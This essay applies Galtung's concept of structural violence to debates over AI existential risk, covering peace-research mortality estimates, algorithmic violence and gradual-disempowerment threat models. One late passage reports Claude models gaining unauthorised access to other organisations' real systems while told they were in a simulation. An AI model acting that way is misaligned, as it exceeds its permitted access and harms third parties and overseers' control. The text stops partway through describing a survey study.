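# Galtung's Structural Violence and the Framing of AI Catastrophe as an Event

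## What Galtung meant by structural violence

Structural violence is avoidable harm that a social structure causes without any identifiable person committing it. The Norwegian sociologist Johan Galtung (1930–2024) set out the concept in a 1969 article. Typical cases are early death and illness among poor people in places where the means to prevent them exist. More recently, critics of the argument that artificial intelligence could destroy humanity have borrowed the idea because they think fear of a sudden future catastrophe draws attention away from diffuse harm that is already happening.

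Galtung took degrees in statistics and sociology, founded what became the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) in 1959 and started the *Journal of Peace Research* five years later, according to PRIO's obituary. The 1969 article appeared in that journal during what Wallensteen (2024), in *Johan Galtung 1930-2024*, considers Galtung's most productive years. Wallensteen thinks Galtung later turned to polemics that fell short of his own earlier standards.

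In *Violence, Peace, and Peace Research*, Galtung (1969) complained that people used the word "peace" to promote almost any policy, including irrigation and tourism, however thin the connection. He kept the ordinary idea that peace is the absence of violence, so his definition of peace depended on how he defined violence. Narrowly understood, violence is bodily harm that somebody intends and inflicts. By that definition, a country without war or assault would be peaceful even if half its people died young for lack of food that others were hoarding. Galtung thought an ideal of peace that allowed this was not worth much. He wanted a broader concept of violence, but not one that covered everything bad, so he required it to be "a logical extension, not merely a list of undesirables".

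### The gap between potential and actual

For Galtung, violence is present when something influences people so that their actual physical and mental condition is worse than it could have been. He also defines it more briefly as "the cause of the difference between the potential and the actual", where the potential is whatever people can reach with the knowledge and resources that exist at the time. Violence therefore includes anything that widens this gap or stops it from closing.

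His main example is tuberculosis. In the eighteenth century nobody could cure the disease, so a death from it involved no gap between the potential and the actual, and therefore no violence. Someone who dies of it today dies of violence, even if the death is medically identical, because other people now have the means to prevent it. Similarly, Galtung holds that a life expectancy of thirty years would be a sign of violence now, though it was not in the neolithic period.

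A gap between the potential and the actual can open because some group monopolises knowledge or resources, or spends them on other things, so that people do not get means that exist. It can also open because somebody destroys the means, as a killer does. War does both, since it kills people and absorbs money and skill that could have narrowed the gap.

In the main text, Galtung says that earthquake deaths are not violence, since nobody can yet prevent them, but he qualifies this in a footnote. If some families live in solid concrete houses and others in shacks that collapse at the first tremor, the earthquake is unavoidable but the difference in who dies may not be, and he is willing to call the difference in housing structural violence.

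The potential level also changes over time. A scientist who finds a cure raises it, and deaths that were once bad luck begin to count as violence, though Galtung allows for a lag while the discovery spreads. Pollution, hoarding and overuse of resources can lower the potential. Galtung refuses to assume that the potential and actual levels must converge as history goes on, and calls that assumption an ideology.

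Galtung's definition requires some way to estimate the potential. For length of life, he rejects the age of the oldest living person, who may simply have lucky genes, and suggests the average among those who already benefit fully from existing knowledge and resources. This is workable once somebody decides how large that group is. Mental potential is much harder to estimate. Galtung counts a shortfall in literacy as violence but not a shortfall in Christianity, because nearly everyone values literacy and people disagree about Christianity. He admits that this test is "by no means satisfactory", and it does look like the weak point of the definition, since it would not count women's illiteracy as violence in a society that agreed women had no need to read. *Cultural Violence* (Galtung, 1990) helps somewhat by describing violence as avoidable insults to four classes of basic human needs (survival,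 well-being, identity and freedom), but it still refers to what is potentially possible.

### Who acts, and whether the harm has happened yet

Galtung divides violence along six lines:

- It works on the body or on the mind.
- It works through punishment or through reward. Consumer societies, he suggests, pay people to stay within a narrow range of lives.
- It hurts someone or, like a nuclear test staged as a threat, hurts nobody yet.
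- Somebody commits it, or nobody does.
- It is intended or unintended.
- It is manifest or latent.

The distinction Galtung calls most important is whether the violence has an actor. If it does, it is direct, or "personal"; if not, it is structural. A husband who beats his wife commits direct violence, but when a million husbands keep a million wives in ignorance, the violence is structural. An army that starves a besieged city commits direct violence, while people who starve because of how the world economy works suffer structural violence.

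The example of the million husbands complicates the distinction between direct and structural violence, because each husband is presumably doing something. Galtung recognises that one might doubt there are two kinds of violence, since a structure is only an abstraction unless individuals uphold it, and a man who acts violently is often doing what others expect of him. He answers that direct violence reaches the victim straight from somebody's act, whereas structural violence comes through an arrangement sustained by the combined behaviour of many people. The two also differ in how far the harm depends on particular people. A feudal hierarchy harms those at the bottom whoever fills the posts, whereas a bully stays violent in almost any setting. On this reading, the ignorance of the million wives is structural because the arrangement would persist even if one husband became enlightened.

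Galtung defined structural violence entirely by its consequences, regardless of intention. He thought that ethical systems aimed at intended harm, as he believed the Judaeo-Christian and Roman traditions were, catch "the small fry" and let the big fish go. He was still careful about blame, and avoided the word "exploitation" partly because the verb "exploit" invites unfounded accusations that somebody planned the harm. He also left open whether the people at the top of a harmful structure should be called violent. Later critics questioned whether the harm itself should be called violence.

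Latent violence is harm that is not occurring but could easily come about. Galtung describes an unstable equilibrium in which a small challenge would set off a great deal of killing, and he wanted a way to say that violence is in some sense already present before the first shot. Structural violence can also be latent, as when a fairly equal society has no protection against a slide into rigid hierarchy. His example is a revolution won by a strictly hierarchical army, which may slide back into hierarchy after a brilliant start. Latent violence is similar to a risk, but Galtung attaches no probability to it and gives no threshold beyond the word "easily".

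### The six mechanisms

If nobody needs to hit anybody, something else must keep the unequal distribution in place. Galtung's account starts from actors, who may be people, towns or whole nations. They deal with one another in several systems at once, such as trade and politics, and hold a rank in each. Actors also nest inside one another, as individuals do in a town and towns in a country. He then names six features that preserve inequality:

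1. *Linear ranking order*: for any two actors, it is clear which is higher.
2. *Acyclical interaction pattern*: only one correct path connects any actor with any other.
3. *Correlation between rank and centrality*: the higher the actor, the more central its place in the network.
4. *Congruence between the systems*: the networks have the same shape in each system.
5. *Concordance between the ranks*: an actor who is high in one system tends to be high in the others.
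6. *High rank coupling between levels*: the top actor at one level represents it at the level above.

An invented village on a large estate shows how these work together. Everyone knows the ranking of landowner, steward, tenant and labourer. A labourer can get a loan only by asking the steward, who asks the landowner. Work and the settling of quarrels follow the same chain. The landowner is also the richest and best-educated person in the village, chairs its council, and speaks for it in the provincial capital. When the province has money for a clinic, the landowner hears about it first and has it built beside the estate office, a day's walk from the labourers' huts. Nobody has threatened anyone, and the landowner may be a kind man, but a labourer's daughter still dies of tuberculosis in a province that has the drugs to treat it. When the landowner dies, an heir takes over his position.

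Galtung explains the mechanisms mostly by imagining arrangements without them. A government might send its foreign minister abroad instead of its president, or a factory its deputy manager instead of its manager. A country might conduct its international politics from a small town while another city dominates its economy and culture. Low-ranking actors might deal with each other directly. Each change would weaken whoever is at the top. Changing the representative does this because the person who represents a group to outsiders also controls what the group hears from them.

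Galtung also makes the strong claim that social systems tend to develop all six features unless people deliberately and persistently prevent it. For example, he says that if the classes on trains are abolished, the upper classes will travel by plane. He argues that individuals differ in ways that affect how they treat one another, and that people who already have some high ranks tend to gain others. He concedes that a clean test is impossible, because even a group stranded on an island would have grown up in a society with ranks, so the claim remains a conjecture.

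### Why direct violence gets noticed

"Personal violence shows", Galtung writes, and he gives several reasons why structural violence does not. Personal violence has the form of a simple sentence, with a subject, a verb and an object, so it is easy to see and describe. Its victims usually know what is happening and can complain, while the victims of structural violence may have come to accept that nothing is wrong. Personal violence also fluctuates as wars begin and end, while structural violence stays roughly level. Galtung compares structural violence to "tranquil waters" on which personal violence makes the waves, though there may be far more structural violence than personal violence.

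He concedes that the point about stability is "to a large extent tautological", since anything built into a social structure will last about as long as the structure. He also does not think the blindness is permanent. In a static society, structural violence seems as natural as air, but in a fast-changing one it becomes conspicuous. He expects people to concentrate on direct violence after a war and to turn to structural violence as the memory fades, which is roughly how he explains the shift in his own field during the 1960s.

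News made the imbalance worse. In *The Structure of Foreign News*, Galtung and Ruge (1965) compared a newspaper to a radio that picks up only some frequencies. A daily paper registers events that can begin and end between two issues, so it reports a murder or the inauguration of a dam, but not the dam's construction. Galtung and Ruge added that reporters prefer events they can attribute to a named person, perhaps because a story about a person can rest on one interview, while a story about a structure takes many interviews and much data. They derived these factors from general reasoning about perception, not from observing journalists at work, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. In the 1969 article, Galtung noted that cameras could film structural violence, but the prevailing idea of what news is stood in the way.

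By 1990 he had summarized the contrast: "Direct violence is an event; structural violence is a process". He compared direct violence to an earthquake and structural violence to the movement of the tectonic plates beneath it.

### Nuclear war in Europe and the toll in the Americas

Galtung argues that structural violence is easy to miss, then asks whether it is also the more important kind. In principle, he says, one could estimate how long people would live if all available resources went into prolonging life and were shared equally, subtract how long they do live, and compare the loss with the deaths from war. Galtung did not attempt such a count himself, though other researchers later did. He doubted that any general answer would hold for all times and places.

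Galtung contrasts two continents at the end of the 1960s. In Europe the danger was latent direct violence, which might erupt into nuclear war. In the Americas, "and not only there", manifest structural violence was already causing "an annual toll of nuclear magnitudes". He gives no figure for this toll, and his conclusion is milder than the phrase suggests. He keeps a possible war on the research agenda alongside the deaths already happening each year, proposing that peace researchers in the Americas concentrate on structural violence and those in Europe on direct violence.

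Galtung wrote that it is a fallacy to overlook structural violence, but also a fallacy to direct all attention against it. He thought researchers who care only about direct violence gradually come to accept "law and order" societies in which injustice continues quietly, while those who care only about injustice come to accept bloodshed as a minor sacrifice, and it then tends to spread within their own ranks. He therefore defined peace as the absence of both direct violence (negative peace) and structural violence (positive peace), and declined to rank the two. He said both harms are so large that comparing them seems meaningless, which is hard to reconcile with his discussion of nuclear magnitudes a couple of pages earlier. Anyone who cites the toll of structural violence to show that it matters more than the threat of war is therefore using only half of his position.

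### Existential risk and event framing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom started from a different worry, that new technologies might end human history. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, sorts risks by how many people they affect and whether the victims can recover. An existential risk is global and terminal, meaning that its adverse outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". Later definitions vary. Vold and Harris (2021), in *How Does Artificial Intelligence Pose an Existential Risk?*, report that most scholars agree human extinction qualifies, and that most definitions also include other outcomes, such as the worldwide collapse of civilisation.

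Bostrom's definition does not require the loss to be quick. His classification includes "bangs", in which intelligent life dies out in a relatively sudden disaster, and "whimpers", in which an advanced civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses what we value. He calls bangs the most obvious kind, and much of the later literature has focused on them. This is event framing, which treats a catastrophe as a sudden, datable occurrence with an identifiable trigger. Liu, Lauta and Maas (2024), in *Governing Boring Apocalypses*, call it an "event-focus" and object that it admits only discrete events that lead to humanity's end within a fairly short time. They accept Bostrom's account of which outcomes to avoid, but think researchers have studied too narrow a range of paths to them. Some authors adopt the framing openly. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, quotes the philosopher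 Toby Ord, who takes a catastrophe to be "a single decisive event" rather than a combination of events that is bad in sum.

Galtung and Bostrom both measure loss against a potential, and both describe wars as disturbances on water, though the comparison does not imply that one borrowed from the other. Bostrom calls the worst disasters of the past, including both world wars, "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life" because humanity as a whole recovered. Galtung uses calm water to represent conditions in which people are dying unnoticed.

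Galtung's "potential" is what living people could achieve with the knowledge and resources of their own day, whereas Bostrom's is what intelligent life from Earth could become over all future time. A world in which millions die each year of curable disease therefore has an enormous gap between the potential and the actual on Galtung's measure. On Bostrom's, it is endurable so long as humanity can eventually recover, although he insists that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

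Galtung's measure also leaves out a permanent fall in what is possible, which is the loss Bostrom's definition was written to capture. Suppose a catastrophe leaves a few survivors with no medicine and no means of ever making it again. Their potential has fallen to the level of their actual condition. Read strictly, Galtung's definition would count the catastrophe as violence against those it killed, but it would not count a survivor's death from tuberculosis fifty years later. Like the patient in the eighteenth century, that survivor would be beyond any help that existed.

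## Measuring structural violence, and the dispute over calling it violence

In the eight years after Galtung's 1969 article, peace researchers tried three ways of counting the lives lost to structural violence, all based on life expectancy.

Galtung and Høivik (1971), in *Structural and Direct Violence*, wanted a single unit for measuring killing, whether or not it has an identifiable perpetrator. They dealt only with structural violence that kills, and warned that there are many other kinds. They counted years of life lost rather than deaths because a death count, though simplest, treats the death of a child and the death of an adult as equal losses. They defined the potential as what a society could achieve by redistributing the resources it already has. If those resources could give everyone an average of *c* years, the question is whether people lower in the society live shorter lives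 than people higher up. They therefore put social position on a scale from 0 to 1 and treated life expectancy as a function of it.

Suppose *c* is 70 years, and life expectancy rises evenly from 50 at the bottom of the scale to 70 at the top. The average person loses ten years, so a million people lose ten million years in total. If a war killed 100,000 of them, each with forty years left to live, they would lose four million years.

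### Deaths from inequality between countries

Köhler and Alcock (1976), in *An Empirical Table of Structural Violence*, asked how many people die each year because some countries are so much richer than others. The Context Institute, an American non-profit that repeated the calculation with figures for 1979, sets out the method:

1. Plot each country's life expectancy against its national product per person. The curve climbs steeply among poor countries and flattens among rich ones.
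2. Read off the life expectancy at the world's average income. In 1979 that income was about $2,400 a year and the life expectancy was 70. Other things being equal, every country would reach this level if countries shared wealth equally.
3. Estimate each country's yearly deaths by dividing its population by its life expectancy.
4. Subtract the deaths it would have at a life expectancy of 70, and add up the differences.

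In 1979 India had 677 million people and a life expectancy of 52, which gives about 13 million deaths a year. At a life expectancy of 70 it would have had 9.7 million, so the excess was 3.3 million. Worldwide, excess deaths fell from 14 million in 1965, or 23% of all deaths, to 11 million in 1979, or 15%.

Fischer (2015), in *Structural Violence*, calls the 14 million a conservative estimate, because Köhler and Alcock had no data on inequality within countries. But the estimate may also be too high, because the method assumes that a country given the average income would reach the life expectancy that goes with it. Oil exporters such as Libya had high incomes and low life expectancies. China accounted for three-quarters of the fall in the estimate between 1965 and 1979, because it raised its life expectancy from 50 to 64 while it was still poor. Much of the shortfall in life expectancy therefore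 seems to have depended on how governments used the little they had. Galtung could still call that structural violence, but the structure would not be the world distribution of income.

About 140,000 people died in wars in 1965, so on Fischer's figures structural violence killed a hundred times as many. The ratio depends heavily on the year. The Context Institute says its figure of 11 million deaths is only one and a half times the average yearly toll of the Second World War, and it claims that structural violence dwarfs every other kind except nuclear war. These counts also cover only manifest violence. The nuclear war that Galtung feared in Europe adds nothing to the 1965 total, however likely it was, because it did not happen. To include it, a researcher would have to weight its death toll by its probability, but Galtung doesn't assign probabilities to latent violence.

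### How the result depends on the potential

Høivik (1977), in *The Demography of Structural Violence*, connected the two units, deaths and years of life. In a stationary population, where births balance deaths and the mix of ages stays constant, yearly deaths exactly equal the population divided by life expectancy. For example, if everyone in such a population lived for exactly fifty years, one person in fifty would die each year.

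For 1970 Høivik took the world's potential life expectancy to be 72 years and its actual life expectancy to be 53. For every million people, this gives:

- actual deaths: 1,000,000 / 53 ≈ 18,900 a year
- deaths at the potential: 1,000,000 / 72 ≈ 13,900 a year
- excess: about 5,000 a year
- excess as a share of actual deaths: 1 − 53/72 ≈ 0.26

The average person also loses 26% of their possible years, 19 out of 72. The size of the population cancels out, so the share of deaths due to structural violence always equals the share of life years lost. Høivik calls this fraction the index of structural violence. He estimated 18 million such deaths a year worldwide, and the same arithmetic gives about that number for the 3.7 billion people alive in 1970. But the world's population was growing, and a growing population is younger than a stationary one, so simple division overstates its deaths. Høivik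 developed separate methods for growing populations.

Actual life expectancy is recorded, but researchers have to choose the potential life expectancy. In the table, the actual figure stays at 53 years and only the potential figure changes.

| Assumed potential | Basis for it | Share of deaths | Excess deaths per million people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 years | Life expectancy at the world's average income in 1979 | 24% | 4,600 |
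| 72 years | Høivik's figure for 1970 | 26% | 5,000 |
| 76 years | Highest national life expectancy in 1979 | 30% | 5,700 |

Raising the benchmark from 70 to 76 increases the estimated toll by about a quarter, although the actual deaths are unchanged. Seventy is an estimate of what equal sharing would have achieved, while 76 is what people in Iceland, Japan and Sweden already had. Galtung suggested using the average among those who benefit fully from existing resources, which would be 76 or higher. But if the world was too poor to give everyone the living conditions of an Icelander, some of those deaths were unavoidable at the time, and his definition excludes unavoidable deaths. The order of magnitude is fairly reliable, since every row gives roughly a quarter of all deaths, but the exact number is not.

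### Objections to the word

A large toll does not show that "violence" is the right name for it. Hillesund and Østby (2026), in *Inequality, Culture, and Violence*, recall that early critics thought the term covered everything Galtung disliked. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady develops this complaint in his encyclopedia entry *Violence* (1998), arguing that people who talk about violence mean beatings and torture, not unfair taxes or discriminatory housing. He adds that people who use the word more broadly assume violence is always wrong, and so avoid the question of when it is justified. In Melbourne in 1994, a police marksman shot dead a man who had killed two strangers and was still firing at passing motorists. Coady considers the shooting both violent and right.

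Coady prefers a definition close to the dictionary's, in which violence is the use of force to injure people or damage property, though he extends it to psychological force, such as cruelly humiliating a child. This also gives him a modest idea of peace, which does not require justice or prosperity, according to a review of his *Morality and Political Violence* (2008) in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. He would presumably accept that a country can be at peace while many of its people die young, which Galtung found intolerable, and say that something other than a lack of peace is wrong with it.

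The philosopher Mark Vorobej defended Galtung in *Structural Violence* (2008). He found Coady's critique "surprisingly hostile" and argued that a careful reading of Galtung undercuts each of its points. In a later book, *The Concept of Violence* (2016), Vorobej concedes more. He restates Galtung's idea as the claim that violence occurs when someone is worse off overall than she could have been. Francesca Raimondi objects in a review that this drops any reference to social structures, and that on this wording somebody who chooses the wrong career suffers violence. Vorobej's own definition is much narrower and adds to physical and psychological violence only cases in which we allow a creature to endure "a morally intolerable life of extreme misery". He calls these cases "cultural violence", which is not what Galtung meant by the phrase. I think a threshold of this kind is the best answer to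 the charge that every avoidable shortfall becomes violence, but it replaces Galtung's definition instead of defending it.

A narrow definition also has problems. Coady holds that killing someone by slow poisoning over several years is not violence. *What is Violence?*, a chapter on rival definitions, counters with examples from the philosopher John Harris, such as rebels who lock residents in their homes and leave them to starve. A group that renounced only forceful killing could still kill people this way. Harris instead counts an act as violence when it inflicts injury or suffering and the agent knows, or reasonably should know, that it will.

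Harris's definition also helps answer the complaint that structural violence hides who is responsible. A landowner who has the clinic built a day's walk from the labourers' huts ought to have known that they could hardly reach it, but an observer who blames "the structure" may never ask about that decision. Observers can ask about it under Galtung's account, since he thinks many people's combined behaviour sustains a structure, but they can also apply his definition without doing so.

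In *Twelve Friendly Quarrels with Johan Galtung* (1977), the economist Kenneth Boulding objected that the word "violence" likens poverty to a thug beating someone up or a conqueror stealing land, which he thought was a misleading model of how poverty arises. The Context Institute, however, cites research that traces much poverty in the Third World to conquests, often colonial, whose victors took the good land and arranged rents, taxes and laws to suit themselves. Galtung's concept describes such cases well because these arrangements have outlived the conquerors.

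More fundamentally, Boulding argued that very different processes sustain poverty and violence, so joining them distracts researchers from the structures that do lead to violence. Coady saw the same danger, and wrote that better gun control might reduce violence in the United States but do nothing about poverty. In 2008 he warned that the wide definition encourages a "cosy but ultimately stultifying belief" in one problem with one set of remedies. Galtung did not hold that belief. He gave the two kinds of violence separate names, thought either could exist without the other, and recommended different research for Europe and the Americas.

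### What has proved testable

Whether the two problems share causes is partly an empirical question. In the *Journal of Global Security Studies*, Hillesund and Østby review decades of statistical work on inequality and political violence within countries. They find little evidence that economic inequality between individuals causes civil war. It correlates with riots, strikes and assassinations, but most of these correlations disappear once researchers control for social mobility. Inequality between ethnic or other cultural groups is much more consistently associated with violence, including civil war, terrorism and riots. Most of the studies cannot support strong causal claims, but they suggest that Boulding was roughly right about inequality between individuals and too quick to separate the two problems where whole groups are worse off.

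An older conjecture of Galtung's has less support. In 1964 he proposed that aggression comes mostly from people who rank high in one respect and low in others, such as educated people with no political influence, because they have both a grievance and the means to act on it. The evidence so far suggests instead that groups that are both poor and politically excluded are the most likely to fight civil wars. Hillesund and Østby think it is too early to discard the idea, because excluded groups that are better off seem more inclined to nonviolent protest. Evidence on how war affects inequality is thin and mixed. The world wars seem to have reduced inequality, while civil wars tend to raise it for years afterwards.

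All this work tests the effects of inequality and leaves open whether inequality is itself violence. Hillesund and Østby say that, to their knowledge, conflict researchers have not tried to quantify structural violence as such, and that Galtung probably did not intend his concepts to be measurable. The mortality studies of the 1970s are hard to reconcile with both remarks, because they tried to quantify one part of structural violence, the deaths it causes, and Galtung co-wrote one of the studies.

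### Slow violence and algorithmic violence

In their introduction to a journal issue on Galtung's legacy, Schneider and Gleditsch (2026) report that the concept of structural violence has reached a much wider audience while losing relevance to mainstream peace studies. Writers in other fields have coined related terms. In *Slow Violence and the Environmentalism of the Poor* (2011), the literary scholar Rob Nixon uses "slow violence" for harm that happens gradually and out of sight, with delayed effects scattered across time and space. Nixon's term concerns the pace of the harm, whereas Galtung's concerns the absence of an actor. A company that poisons a river for thirty years commits slow violence, even though it is an identifiable actor. When an earthquake flattens only the shacks of the poor, the harm is structural, even though it takes less than a minute.

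In computing, Joy Buolamwini applies Galtung's term to AI, while the artist and researcher Mimi Onuoha proposed a new one, "algorithmic violence." Onuoha (2017), in *On Algorithmic Violence*, uses it for the harm done when an algorithm or other automated decision-making system keeps people from meeting their basic needs. Onuoha's examples include ride-hailing apps that steer drivers into trips that leave them with less pay, and software that rejects job applications for lacking the right keywords. Another example, the unease of seeing an advertisement for the same T-shirt on every website for the rest of the day, is hard to fit under the definition because the advertisement keeps nobody from meeting a basic need.

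The dispute over breadth soon arose in this field too. *Toward a Critique of Algorithmic Violence* (Bellanova, Irion and colleagues, 2021) is a discussion among six researchers. In it, Kristina Irion asks whether the critique becomes meaningless if nearly all use of data counts as violent and there is no non-violent alternative, and suggests keeping the word for algorithms that "mean and do harm". Rune Saugmann replies that Google played a part in spreading extremism through YouTube without intending harm, and that the new term is valuable because it exposes practices that fall outside the traditional idea of violence.

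In *Algoritemsko nasilje* ("Algorithmic Violence"), the Slovenian philosopher Vojko Strahovnik (2024) accepts that such practices deserve attention but is not persuaded that they should be called violence. He asks for a good example that other words cannot describe. He thinks "bias", "discrimination", "exclusion" and "lack of transparency" are more exact terms, and more useful to anyone trying to reduce the harm. When an image generator draws Black families inaccurately, for instance, the fault may lie in training data that already favoured other groups, and the word "bias" directs attention to the data. He notes that the EU's AI Act does not use the term "algorithmic violence". The Act names particular practices, such as manipulation, and treats AI used in hiring and managing workers as high-risk, partly because such systems can perpetuate past discrimination.

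Strahovnik also argues that attributing violence to an algorithm can obscure the people who built it and chose to use it. He adds that an algorithm is at most one part of a social structure, so it contributes to structural violence only if the structure as a whole produces such violence.

His advice works best when a system has a specific fault that somebody can find and correct, and is less helpful when the system works as its owners intend. A delivery app might treat every driver alike and pay them all too little to live on. "Bias" and "discrimination" do not fit this case, and Galtung avoided "exploitation" because it invites accusations that somebody planned the harm. "Structural violence" fits, provided the structure includes both the app and the labour market that leaves drivers with no better work.

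## How critics use structural violence against existential-risk arguments about AI

In *Unmasking AI* (2023), the computer scientist Joy Buolamwini uses the concept of structural violence, a term she credits to Galtung, to argue against the fixation on superintelligent machines that might wipe out humanity. She writes that people who see physical violence as the ultimate harm easily forget structural violence. She argues that AI adds to structural violence when it helps to deny people health care, housing and work, and that AI systems "can kill us slowly" in this way.

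In an interview with IEEE Spectrum (2024), Buolamwini said the "x-risk" that concerned her was the risk of being "excoded", which she defined as being harmed by AI systems. Her book's examples include a patient who goes without care because a hospital used AI to decide whom to treat first, and a tenant who cannot rent a home because a screening algorithm rejected the application.

Both examples fit Galtung's definition fairly well, since the treatment and the housing exist and somebody does not get them. But "harmed by AI systems" also covers much that Galtung would call direct violence, such as a drone strike ordered by an army. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) criticises Buolamwini for moving between weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without separating them. The criticism seems fair, though she is clear about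 what she wants done. She supports a ban on autonomous weapons and does not oppose preventing lethal AI, but she doubts that AI will threaten humanity's existence by becoming a superintelligent agent.

A lawsuit in California indicates the scale on which people might be excoded. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty, says employers using Workday's screening software rejected him for more than a hundred jobs. In May 2025 a federal judge let his age-discrimination claim go forward on behalf of other applicants aged forty and over. According to Workday, employers rejected 1.1 billion applications through its software in the period at issue. Workday denies that the software discriminates, and the judge did not rule on whether it does.

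Most of the 1.1 billion rejections were unavoidable, so the figure doesn't measure how many people were harmed. If a hundred people apply for one job, ninety-nine will be rejected whatever software the employer uses. If Mobley is right, the software harmed older applicants by making their rejection more likely. Because many employers use the same product, an applicant rejected by one may be rejected by the others for the same reason, even if no manager meant to exclude older workers.

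### The argument in four steps

Other critics make a similar case without relying on Galtung. In *AI and the falling sky*, Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue that existential risk makes such good headlines that people give it too much weight and neglect biased algorithms, misinformation and the loss of privacy. In one of their examples, an average American household can generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90% of people have no internet access, generates none. Developers who train AI on the available data will therefore overlook Mozambicans' needs without anybody having chosen to, which makes the harm structural. Jecker and colleagues also argue that companies that profit from AI have a conflict of interest when they lead the debate about its ethics.

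In *AI going rogue?*, Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed what AI development depends on, such as chips, investment, server farms and the companies that own them. Most papers treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing. Bareis and colleagues want researchers to turn to how society uses AI in the "here and now", and mention the market power of the largest technology companies and AI-assisted policing of vulnerable groups.

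Put together, the critics' argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI already causes structural harm.
2. Existential-risk arguments picture a sudden, hypothetical event.
3. Attention to that event draws resources and legislation away from present harm.
4. So present harm should come first.

Not every critic accepts all of it. Jecker and colleagues, for instance, recommend taking existential risk seriously alongside present harms.

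Hardly anyone disputes that AI already does some structural harm. Jecker and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which the language model GPT-4 recommended different diagnoses and treatments depending on a patient's race or gender. The amount of harm is far less clear. To show that AI kills slowly, a researcher would have to estimate how long people would have lived if the hospital or employer had not used it, and account for the fact that the doctor or recruiter it replaced may also have been biased. Buolamwini offers no such estimate. AI also prevents some harm, and Jecker and colleagues point to two new antibiotics that researchers found with its help. For these reasons, nobody can yet compare AI's toll with the tolls that peace researchers calculated in the 1970s.

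### Does existential risk need a sudden event?

Critics are right that much of the literature frames AI catastrophe as an event. Some more recent work does not, and it starts from the same harms the critics list.

The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh calls the usual picture "decisive" existential risk and contrasts it with accumulative existential risk, in which many smaller harms compound over time. Kasirzadeh borrows from systems analysis, the study of how connected parts affect one another, and illustrates the idea with an imagined world in 2040. The process has four stages:

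1. *Disruptions begin in separate places.* Criminals break into household devices, propagandists flood the internet with fakes, and automation eliminates nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.
2. *They spread through connected systems.* Attackers link the hacked devices into networks that can overload power grids. Unemployment unsettles politics as well as the economy.
3. *They amplify one another.* A government increases surveillance, citizens resist, and the government responds with still more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions.
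4. *The weakened system passes a threshold.* A shock that a healthier society would have survived now sets off failures in one system after another, until civilisation collapses and cannot recover.

No stage requires superintelligence, and each disruption on its own looks like an ordinary social problem. However, Kasirzadeh's definition still ends with "a triggering event". In her account, gradual causes lead to a sudden collapse, much as Galtung's latent violence needs only a small challenge to set it off. A critic could fairly say that she still frames catastrophe as an event.

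In *A polycrisis threat model for AI*, Bales (2025), a philosopher at Oxford, sets aside most of what makes existential-risk scenarios sound like science fiction. He assumes that power stays divided among many people and institutions, that change is slow enough for humans to follow, and that no AI agent pursues a goal so insatiably that it tries to take over the world. He argues that AI will still cause several distinct harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, easier access to biological weapons, accidents and falling wages, and that these harms will interact and do much more damage than the sum of what each would do alone. He concludes that the total could be large enough to "cause or constitute" an existential catastrophe.

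A catastrophe that the harms cause may still happen at a particular moment, whereas one that they constitute is the state the world has reached, such as a permanent dictatorship that tightened its hold over decades. As a hypothetical example of how harms interact, automation might put millions of people out of work while disinformation destroys their trust in the government that could support them. A society might cope with either problem alone, but each makes the other harder to solve.

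Bales says he wants only to show that such a crisis is plausible enough to study. He focuses on how things could go wrong and leaves out possibilities such as AI helping defenders against cyberattacks more than it helps attackers. His model shows that existential catastrophe does not require a single event, but it gives no reason to think a catastrophe of this kind is likely.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit and colleagues, 2025) goes furthest in describing a catastrophe without a single event. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve human interests partly because they need people. Employers need workers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have some reason to keep people reasonably healthy and content. That reason weakens as AI takes over this work. For example, a state that gets most of its revenue from taxing AI companies can neglect its citizens without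 losing much revenue. People might try to use their votes to protect their incomes, or their spending to influence politics, but they would be losing political and economic power at the same time. Humanity could permanently lose control of its future without any AI system rebelling, anyone planning the outcome, or the loss happening on an identifiable day.

How serious this danger is depends on whether people would keep enough political control to retain a share of the wealth once their labour had lost its value. Pensioners in many countries keep a share without working, but the state still depends on other workers and voters. Kulveit and colleagues describe a world without that dependence, and there is no historical case to test their account against.

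Bareis and colleagues searched for papers in September 2024, so their review could not have included Bales or *Gradual Disempowerment*. Their complaint that authors leave out ownership, institutions and politics fits the older literature better than these later works, which are largely about those subjects.

Human extinction by AI remains "hypothetical", but AI has already taken harmful actions that its developers did not intend. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four occasions on which its Claude models, told that they were in a simulation, gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems.

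The gradual accounts only partly resolve the dispute. On these accounts, someone who fights disinformation or mass unemployment today is also reducing existential risk, but Kasirzadeh notes that not all social risks have existential implications. A hospital algorithm that keeps one patient from a transplant does not threaten civilisation, yet in Buolamwini's view it matters just as much. A critic who defended such patients by linking their treatment to human extinction would be accepting the ranking of harms that the critics set out to challenge.

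### Does existential risk distract from present harm?

The claim about distraction is the easiest part of the argument to test. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

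Hoes and Gilardi randomly assigned participants to four groups. One group read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Another read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the writing style the same across topics. In the last and largest study, participants then rated whether AI was capable of causing each kind of outcome, how likely that outcome was within ten years, and how great its impact would be.

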